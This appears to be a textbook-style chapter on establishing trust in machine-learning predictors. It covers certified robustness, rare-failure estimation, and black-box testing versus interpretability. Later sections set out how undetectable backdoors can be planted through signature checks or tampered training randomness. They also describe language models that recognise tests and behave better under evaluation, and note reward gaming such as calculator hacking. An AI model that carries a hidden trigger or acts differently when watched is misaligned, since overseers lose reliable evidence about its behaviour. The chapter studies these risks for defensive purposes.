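Smoothness gives proofs of this kind without examining every unit. If the logit margin can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the predicted label is the same for every input within a distance $\gamma/L$ of an input with margin $\gamma$. One test therefore covers a small ball of inputs, but covering a 20-dimensional space still takes an enormous number of these balls, as it does with grid cells.

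For large networks, a useful value of $L$ is hard to obtain. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the predictor. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. For normally distributed noise, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how stable this label is in terms of the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ and the share $p$ of noisy copies that receive the label.

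1. Of all classifiers with this share, the one whose vote is easiest to overturn has a flat boundary between the winning label and the rest.
2. If an attacker moves the input a distance $r$ straight towards that boundary, the share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.
3. The label keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which means as long as
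$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, no change of size below 0.64 can alter the answer. The developer has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee again has a small chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the guarantee at 99.9% confidence only covers changes smaller than about $3.8\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test photographs for changes of size up to 0.5, where size is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes and pixel values range from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a photograph with about 150,000 pixel values, a change of size 0.5 alters each value by a third of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. A two-degree rotation would usually be a much larger change by this measure, so the certificate would not cover it.

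Like an invariance test, a certificate of stability doesn't show that the answer is right. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) aims for guaranteed correctness instead. Its learner considers every rule in a chosen class that fits all the training data. If the true rule is in the class, it is one of these, so any answer they all agree on must be right. The learner gives no guarantee for inputs on which they disagree.

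Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood value exceeds some unknown threshold. The highest healthy value in the training data is 3.1, and the lowest diseased value is 3.4. Every threshold that fits the data lies between these, so a patient with a value of 4.0 certainly has the disease. That answer would be correct even if someone had altered the value by less than 0.6. The guarantee applies to each value separately, so it holds whether or not future patients resemble the earlier ones.

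Balcan and colleagues show that the region with guarantees can remain large under some shifts, for example when a flat boundary separates the classes and the inputs follow certain well-behaved distributions. The guarantee depends on choosing a set of candidate predictors that is small but contains the correct one. Large networks can fit almost any labels, so two of them may match all the training data and disagree nearly everywhere else. The learner could then guarantee almost nothing.

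### Structure that makes the space smaller

Almost all of the $10^{236}$ possible 28×28-pixel black-and-white images look like static. Real digits differ in a few ways, such as slant, thickness and size. If five such factors described them completely, a grid with ten steps per factor would have 100,000 cells, few enough to test every one. The grid would cover the inputs seen in deployment only if they varied in the same five ways. A scratched lens would add a sixth factor, and an attacker could alter images in ways that none of these factors describe.

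Kim and colleagues studied language models on spaces of this size. Building on the arithmetic templates of GSM-Symbolic, they made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems. They ran three fairly small models several times on every version and took the majority answer for each. The failures clustered on particular values. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures were on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a template about sweetened coffee, 86% of another model's failures were on versions with a ratio of sugar to one cup of water, where the model added an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons.

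### Searching where failures are likely

When failures cluster, a tester can sample more often where they occur and correct for it with importance weights. Suppose a program fails once in 100,000 uses, and all its failures lie in a group that makes up 0.1% of inputs. Within that group it fails 1% of the time. If the tester draws 500 inputs from the group and 500 from the rest, about five will fail. Inputs from the group are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimated failure rate is (5 × 1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. A thousand ordinary tests would have a 1% chance of finding any failure.

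The tester first has to find the group. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples problems and makes the values that appear in failures more likely in the next round. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for equally precise estimates. Most of the gains were much smaller, and they nearly vanished when failures were common or spread out. The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, one model failed on 0.025% of problems and another on 0.061%.

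If the search misses a second group of failures, the estimate will probably leave it out. Kim and colleagues therefore draw between 10% and 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. This limits the weights and keeps the estimate correct on average, but it finds an undiscovered group no faster than ordinary testing would. Hidden triggers planted in a model are an extreme case, because nearby inputs may give no sign of them.

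A language model's failures can also be rare among its possible answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of such failures by altering the model's internal activity to make it unsafe, sampling answers from the altered model, and weighting them by how likely the original model is to produce them. The method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include a failure only about 5% of the time.

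Another approach reaches a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the stages were as follows:

1. Of 1,000 random prompts, the top 10% led to responses of more than 878 tokens.
2. The researchers made small random changes to those prompts, kept the ones that stayed above 878 tokens, and found that the top 10% exceeded 1,719.
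3. Starting from those, the top 10% exceeded 8,118.
4. Starting from those, 33.5% reached 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in the same number of runs.

These probabilities depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues turned random numbers into 40-token prompts using a second model's vocabulary. When they switched to a different second model, the estimates changed by up to a factor of about 100. For one Nemotron model, the estimated share of extremely long responses was 55% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in use. The staged estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but nobody has checked the smallest estimates this way.

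Direct checks at much lower probabilities are possible only for small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random text of a given type makes a particular token the top prediction of models with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion), then tested estimation methods limited to $2^{16}$ runs each (about 65,000) on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

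Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and apply importance weights. A third, called quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The search methods were the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between logits, was barely more accurate than giving the same estimate for every token.

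Search fails when inputs that produce a given output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. All outputs are still about equally likely, so the probability of any one is easy to estimate without finding an input that produces it.

Later work ranks the methods differently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the search methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original scoring rule is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using known true probabilities that a developer wouldn't have. The rule also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If the true probability is one in a million, the penalty is 6.7 for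 an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods using a score that stays finite at zero, and added a staged method that works on the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method was best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method was best because it tends to estimate too high. That bias might suit a developer checking for a catastrophic failure, but not one with little time to investigate alarms. All these tests concern a single token in small models, so they provide little evidence about rare failures in long answers or actions.

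### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A model that usually refuses a prompt may still give a harmful answer once in a million attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and study how the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows as the set gets larger.

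$Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67, and then 1.78, so one prompt in 10,000 should exceed $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

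They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast results for simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Such underestimates could falsely reassure developers.

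Risk can also build up even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. With 1,000 test prompts, the method's estimates of this combined risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, and so does a new group of users. The ten highest values may also come from a part of the distribution where the trend hasn't yet begun. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts.

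### Testing on real conversations

Developers can reduce the risk of testing the wrong part of the input space by taking inputs from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

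When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

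The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved, rather than changes in what users wrote. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

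Even a perfect simulation can't rule out failures too rare to show up reliably in its sample. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 replies with no cases, and a checker that would recognise one. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies.

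## When the internals need not be inspected

Most of the methods so far need only a predictor's inputs and outputs, so a clinic could use them on a classifier whose internals it can't inspect. Many institutions think such methods aren't enough without interpretability, the ability to explain a predictor's workings in terms a person can understand. Shen quotes a US standards laboratory, a scientific journal and Google's advice to developers, all of which treat interpretability as necessary or crucial for trust. Shen argues that it is neither necessary nor, by itself, usually sufficient.

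### Shen's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To trust a predictor is to trust it to fulfil a contract.
2. Every such contract concerns the predictor's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs.
3. Someone who can run the predictor on any input can collect evidence about any such behaviour.
4. That person can therefore evaluate the predictor's trustworthiness without inspecting its internals.

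Trust in a colleague also depends on the colleague's good will, but Shen sees nothing like good will in a predictor. A predictor is a function that always gives the same output for the same input, if the random seed counts as part of the input. People may still doubt the motives of the company that sells it, but Shen treats that as a separate problem of trust between people.

To compare testing with inspection, Shen ranks the access that a person can have to a model.

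| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | Someone who sees adverts that a hidden model chose |
| 1 | Run the model in limited ways | A researcher whom a web service allows only a few queries |
| 2 | Run the model at will | An engineer testing a finished network |
| 3 | Run the model at will and see how it reaches its outputs | A developer whose model is a short list of readable rules |

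Level 2 is black-box access, and Shen's claim is that it is enough.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because trustworthiness in Shen's sense is a probability, which anyone can state without evidence. The practical questions are whether running the predictor can change that probability enough to support a decision, and whether inspecting its internals would change it further. Shen concedes that black-box testing can take enormous effort.

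### Why inspection alone is rarely enough

Shen also argues that people usually need to run a predictor before they can trust it, however well they understand its design. A programmer may trust a ten-line program after reading it, but will want to test a long one. Doctors likewise expect a trial of a new drug even if the theory behind it is convincing.

Shen supports this with two results from computer science. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the software that turns readable code into machine instructions, can insert a flaw that appears nowhere in the code. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can always work out a program's behaviour from its code. The theorem has less force here because it concerns programs that might run forever. A network of fixed size with finitely many possible inputs always finishes, so someone could in principle determine everything it does,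 though it might take impossibly long.

Shen accepts that reading the model can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. Anyone who has a network's weights can normally run it too, so developers usually have to decide whether to add inspection to testing, rather than choose between them.

### Systems that have proved themselves in use

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defend interpretability but say that nobody needs an explanation when mistakes have no significant consequences. They say the same when people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real applications, so they trust it even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are ad selection, sorting mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance.

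They argue that in other situations the need for explanation comes from an incomplete statement of the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A clinic that has checked a classifier on 200 scans can put a margin of error on its accuracy. But if the clinic never asked whether the classifier works on children, its statement of the problem is incomplete, and no margin of error accounts for that omission.

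The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that the need for an explanation depends on who wants it. The public may want to know how advertisers profile them, and an engineer may need an explanation to debug a mail sorter or find a security flaw. The objection is fair, but these people want more than assurance that the system works.

In medicine, the case for relying on results is older than machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that doctors themselves often lack the causal knowledge of the body with which medical programs are asked to justify their advice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although no one is yet certain why it works. When causal knowledge is this incomplete, London argues, being able to verify a result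 can matter more than being able to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma defended this position on philosophical grounds in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a program's output if a reliable process produced it. The evidence of reliability includes software tests, robustness checks, the program's track record and expert judgement. They add that a reliable output doesn't determine what the doctor should do. A program may correctly predict that an operation would prolong a patient's life, but the patient may not want it.

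The comparison with drugs also shows the limit of this argument. An aspirin trial supports the drug's use only in patients whose bodies work like the participants', just as a classifier's record supports trusting it only on data like those it was tested on.

### Aims that nobody has written down

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective differs from what they want in practice. For example, an employer wants a hiring program to be ethical and legal as well as good at finding productive staff, but nobody has a formula for ethics. If trust were only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Lipton objects to the premise that a contract can be reduced to measurable behaviour.

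Shen replies that people should state such aims in measurable terms, though this is hard because researchers have dozens of definitions of fairness, some of which contradict each other. Shen concedes that someone who understands a model may see that it is unfair before being able to say which definition it violates.

Suppose a manager reads the rules of a hiring program, finds that it marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and realises that this disadvantages people who took time off to raise children. Anyone can now write a black-box test that adds a gap to an application and checks whether the score falls. Nobody had thought of that test before the manager read the rules. Inspection was useful because it revealed a requirement missing from the contract, which could then be tested without further inspection.

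The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders who refuse credit to identify the main factors behind the credit score, so showing that the score is accurate is not enough. A lender may be able to find these factors without inspecting the model's internals, by changing one input at a time and running the model again.

### Data that the tester doesn't have

Black-box access lets a tester run any input, but the tester still has to obtain the right inputs and know the right answers. Lipton describes a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a tester could not have done this in advance. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the hospital's records, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would get less treatment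 and the prediction would become false.

Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients died but only 5% of those with asthma did. Held-out records would confirm both figures. If the hospital then used the model to send asthma patients home and 20% of them died, the model's estimate would be too low by a factor of four. The data that reveal this error wouldn't exist until the hospital used the model.

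A doctor who could read the model's rules would probably notice at once that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Someone with black-box access could find this too, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. With 50 yes-or-no facts about each patient, changing each in turn takes 51 runs, including the original. Either way, a doctor has to recognise that the result makes no medical sense. The black-box method is much harder when the input is an image, because there is no list of facts to change.

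Shen grants that inspection can reduce the amount of test data needed in such cases, especially when it reveals a fault. In one example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so it would probably fail on sauce without a spoon. If only one photograph of sauce in 50 lacks a spoon, 1,000 random photographs of sauce contain about 20 that test this weakness. A developer who knows about the reliance on spoons can choose photographs without them for the test.

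This advantage is mostly limited to predicting failures, for which finding one wrong reason is enough. Finding many sensible reasons doesn't establish that the model will perform well, because it may also use others that the developer hasn't found.

### Choosing a readable model from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions. Rudin rejects the common objection that such models are less accurate, calling it a myth, at least for data in which each column already means something. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance more than changing the algorithm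 did.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether a person will be arrested again. According to Rudin, it is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, but anyone who read the three rules would see what they leave out.

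Rudin is equally critical of explanations that a second model produces for a black box. Such an explanation can't match the black box on every input, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Even where it gives the same answers, it may use different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Someone who could run COMPAS on inputs of their choice could have learned much more about what it used by changing one input at a time.

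Shen uses the same criticism for the opposite purpose. When an explanation is doubtful, the user has to trust the explanation as well as the model. Shen also cites experiments in which people relied too much on transparent models and were worse at correcting the models' mistakes. In many image and text applications, the best models are not transparent, and a model that fulfils the contract more often is more trustworthy. Lipton adds that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

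The dispute is narrower than it looks, because inspection can be useful even if, as Shen claims, it is unnecessary. If a readable model fulfils the contract as well as a black box does, the developer gains by choosing it and loses nothing. Rudin's evidence favours the readable model for predicting rearrest. For retinal images, Rudin thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and the clinic can check this by testing both models on its own scans.

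### Same answers for different reasons

Suppose that in the developers' data, every diseased eye was scanned with an old camera and every healthy eye with a new one. One classifier detects signs of disease, and another detects the old camera's glare. Both classify every scan correctly, so testing on that data can't distinguish them, but the second will misclassify healthy patients when a clinic scans them with the old camera.

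Marks and colleagues tackled a case like this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier was right about profession 62% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87% of the time. The researchers then tried to find and repair the fault without using the balanced data:

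1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, each of which a person may be able to interpret.
2. They identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the training data.
3. They looked at the text that activated each feature, and judged that 55 of the 67 concerned gender.
4. They switched those 55 off, which raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the final layer raised it to 93%, as good as training on balanced data.

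In this case, inspection supplied information that the available data could not. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a feature that responds to female pronouns is easy to recognise. A feature for "true" would be much harder to distinguish from one for "true according to well-informed people", because both respond to the same statements whenever those people are right.

A tester with black-box access could also have found this fault by changing "she" to "he" in a biography and seeing "nurse" become "professor". Shen's argument allows any input, including invented ones. The fact that two predictors behave identically on one dataset is therefore a serious objection only if nobody can find an input on which they differ, or nobody can tell which answer to it is right. Nobody might be able to tell if the model could answer questions that human experts can't. If two predictors gave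 the same output on every possible input, no contract about behaviour could distinguish them, and there would be no need to.

### Planted triggers

A dishonest developer can keep testers from finding the separating inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, a mechanism that changes the decision when an application carries a secret trigger. It then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

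One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. Put simply, the backdoor works as follows:

1. The company adds a signature check to a normal classifier.
2. The check treats most of the application as a message, and some insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature.
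3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the decision that the company wants. Otherwise it gives its normal decision.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who can only run the original and altered classifiers can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Even someone who has seen triggered applications can't produce a new one. If the signature has 128 bits and only one value is valid, a random guess succeeds once in about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The bank's accuracy test remains sound, because triggered applications hardly ever occur by chance. But the bank can't show by testing that the classifier never approves a loan on a stranger's instructions.

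An engineer who read the altered classifier's code might notice the signature check, but other constructions in the same work are designed to escape inspection. In one, which uses a method called random Fourier features, the company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. If a certain problem related to cryptography is hard to solve, no efficient procedure can distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering, even with the weights and the training data. A similar result holds for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to other popular training methods.

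The suggested defences don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could require proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm with properly generated random numbers. It could also add noise to each application before classifying it, as in randomised smoothing, although this works only if the bank knows how large the trigger's changes can be. Further training by the bank may not help, because backdoors based on digital signatures can remain afterwards.

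An attacker with less control over training has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples, so the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn. Otherwise, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover the backdoor in every setting where it worked for the attacker.

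The defender in this proof benefits more from having labelled examples than from seeing the weights. Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative examples of triggers, and an attacker can make such examples scarce. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions.

### Models that recognise a test

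A language model may behave differently in tests even if no one has planted a trigger. Researchers and developers reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, and that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) lists awareness of being evaluated among the states that tools for reading a model's internals may usefully detect.

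If a model recognises tests, its measured failure rate can be far too low. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. If it misbehaves in 1% of the rest, its failure rate in tests is 0.05%, so it has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.3%, although the true rate in ordinary use is 1%.

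The model is still a function of its input, since it can detect a test only from clues in that input. Any such clues are a distribution shift between test and deployment inputs, which the domain classifier described earlier can help measure. If the best possible classifier could correctly label only 51% of inputs from an equal mix of the two, then no behaviour could be more than 2 percentage points more common in deployment than in tests. But 2 points is a wide margin for a serious failure, and a real domain classifier might miss clues that the model detects.

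Testers can remove many of the clues by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. This is harder for models that act through other software, because the tester has to simulate the software's responses as well.

### Whether inspection fills the gap

Karvonen and colleagues, who worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme and at Anthropic itself, tested whether current tools for reading a model's internals help to explain its behaviour. They built an automated system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

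1. It runs a language model 30 times on each of many prompts.
2. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake.
3. An automated investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the model again, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. An independent judge, also automated, rates how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

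One target model made a mistake in code that generated a random number. The investigator suspected that the names of two parameters had misled the model, and tested this by renaming them.

The researchers then turned the measured results into a prediction task. A separate model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also make five queries to one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two describe the activity in words. All three had helped investigators in earlier exercises look for behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

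Predictors did no better with any of the tools than when they read the exchange alone. This held for two target models, three families of predicting models and many settings, including attempts to help the predictors use the tools better. The tools did sometimes help. In the random-number case, one tool's output described the model as probably producing a whole number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. But in other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The tools' output usually described the suspected cause and the behaviour, both already visible in the text, but almost never whether one caused the other.

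With 30 responses to each version of a prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the experiments can reliably detect only large effects. The negative result is more credible because Anthropic uses such tools in its own safety reports and had no obvious reason to want that result.

Karvonen and colleagues explain why the result doesn't make the tools worthless. They got the correct answers by running the model, which anyone with the same access could also have done, without predicting anything. Developers normally use these tools when they can't get the answer that way. The study also tested simpler behaviours than, say, writing code to fool a grader, which the model might represent more clearly internally. Still, they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on the easier cases, and they recommend treating causal claims based on such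 tools as only suggestive.

The study supports Shen on the questions it tested, because running the model answered them directly. It also gives some reason to doubt that today's tools would work for triggers, recognised tests and questions that nobody can grade, though it did not measure this directly.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what models are thinking, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. In 2025 Nanda argued that neither inspection nor black-box testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people. Inspection tools miss things, so even a thorough search may overlook deception, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is computing against which to check the tools. In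 black-box tests, a capable model may detect that it is being tested and give the answers that testers want.

Nanda recommends combining inspection with tests, since an unreliable tool can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the tests. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their classifier relies on glare, and no available test can determine whether it does. An inspection tool flags 70% of classifiers that rely on glare and 10% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability from 10% to 44%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 3.6%. But the tool's error rates are difficult to measure, because doing so requires models whose workings the developers already know.

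### A checklist

Shen's argument works when running the predictor can produce the evidence the contract requires. The table splits this into six conditions, applied to the eye-scan classifier and to a general-purpose language model.

| Condition | Eye-scan classifier at the clinic | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stated the contract in measurable terms | Yes: at least 75% accuracy on the clinic's patients | For some tasks, but not for aims such as "be fair" |
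| The tester can draw random inputs from actual use | Yes, from the clinic's own scans | Partly, from past conversations, but new uses keep appearing |
| Someone can tell which outputs are right | Yes, if doctors confirm the diagnoses | For short factual answers, but often not for long or expert work |
| The failures that matter are common enough to show up in the sample | Yes for average accuracy, no for a rare type of camera | No, if one failure in a billion uses would be a disaster |
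| The predictor receives the same kind of input in tests as in use | Yes, if the clinic tests on ordinary scans | Not reliably, because prompts can reveal that they are tests |
| Nobody has planted a trigger, or the contract tolerates one | Depends on who trained it and how | Hard to establish, since few users can check how a developer trained it |

The clinic can judge average accuracy without inspecting the classifier's internals by testing it on a random sample of the clinic's own scans with confirmed diagnoses. It has to repeat the test when its camera or patients change. Testing on more scans won't assure the clinic that the vendor hasn't planted a trigger. For that, it needs evidence about how the vendor trained the classifier.

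A company can use the same reasoning for a language model that sorts its incoming mail, provided that staff check a random sample and an occasional mistake does little harm. Several conditions for this reasoning aren't met when the promise is that the model will never help anyone build a weapon. Inspecting the model's internals may reveal evidence that tests miss, but current tools can't establish that the promise will hold. The developer can still restrict who uses the model and what it can do, so that less depends on the promise.
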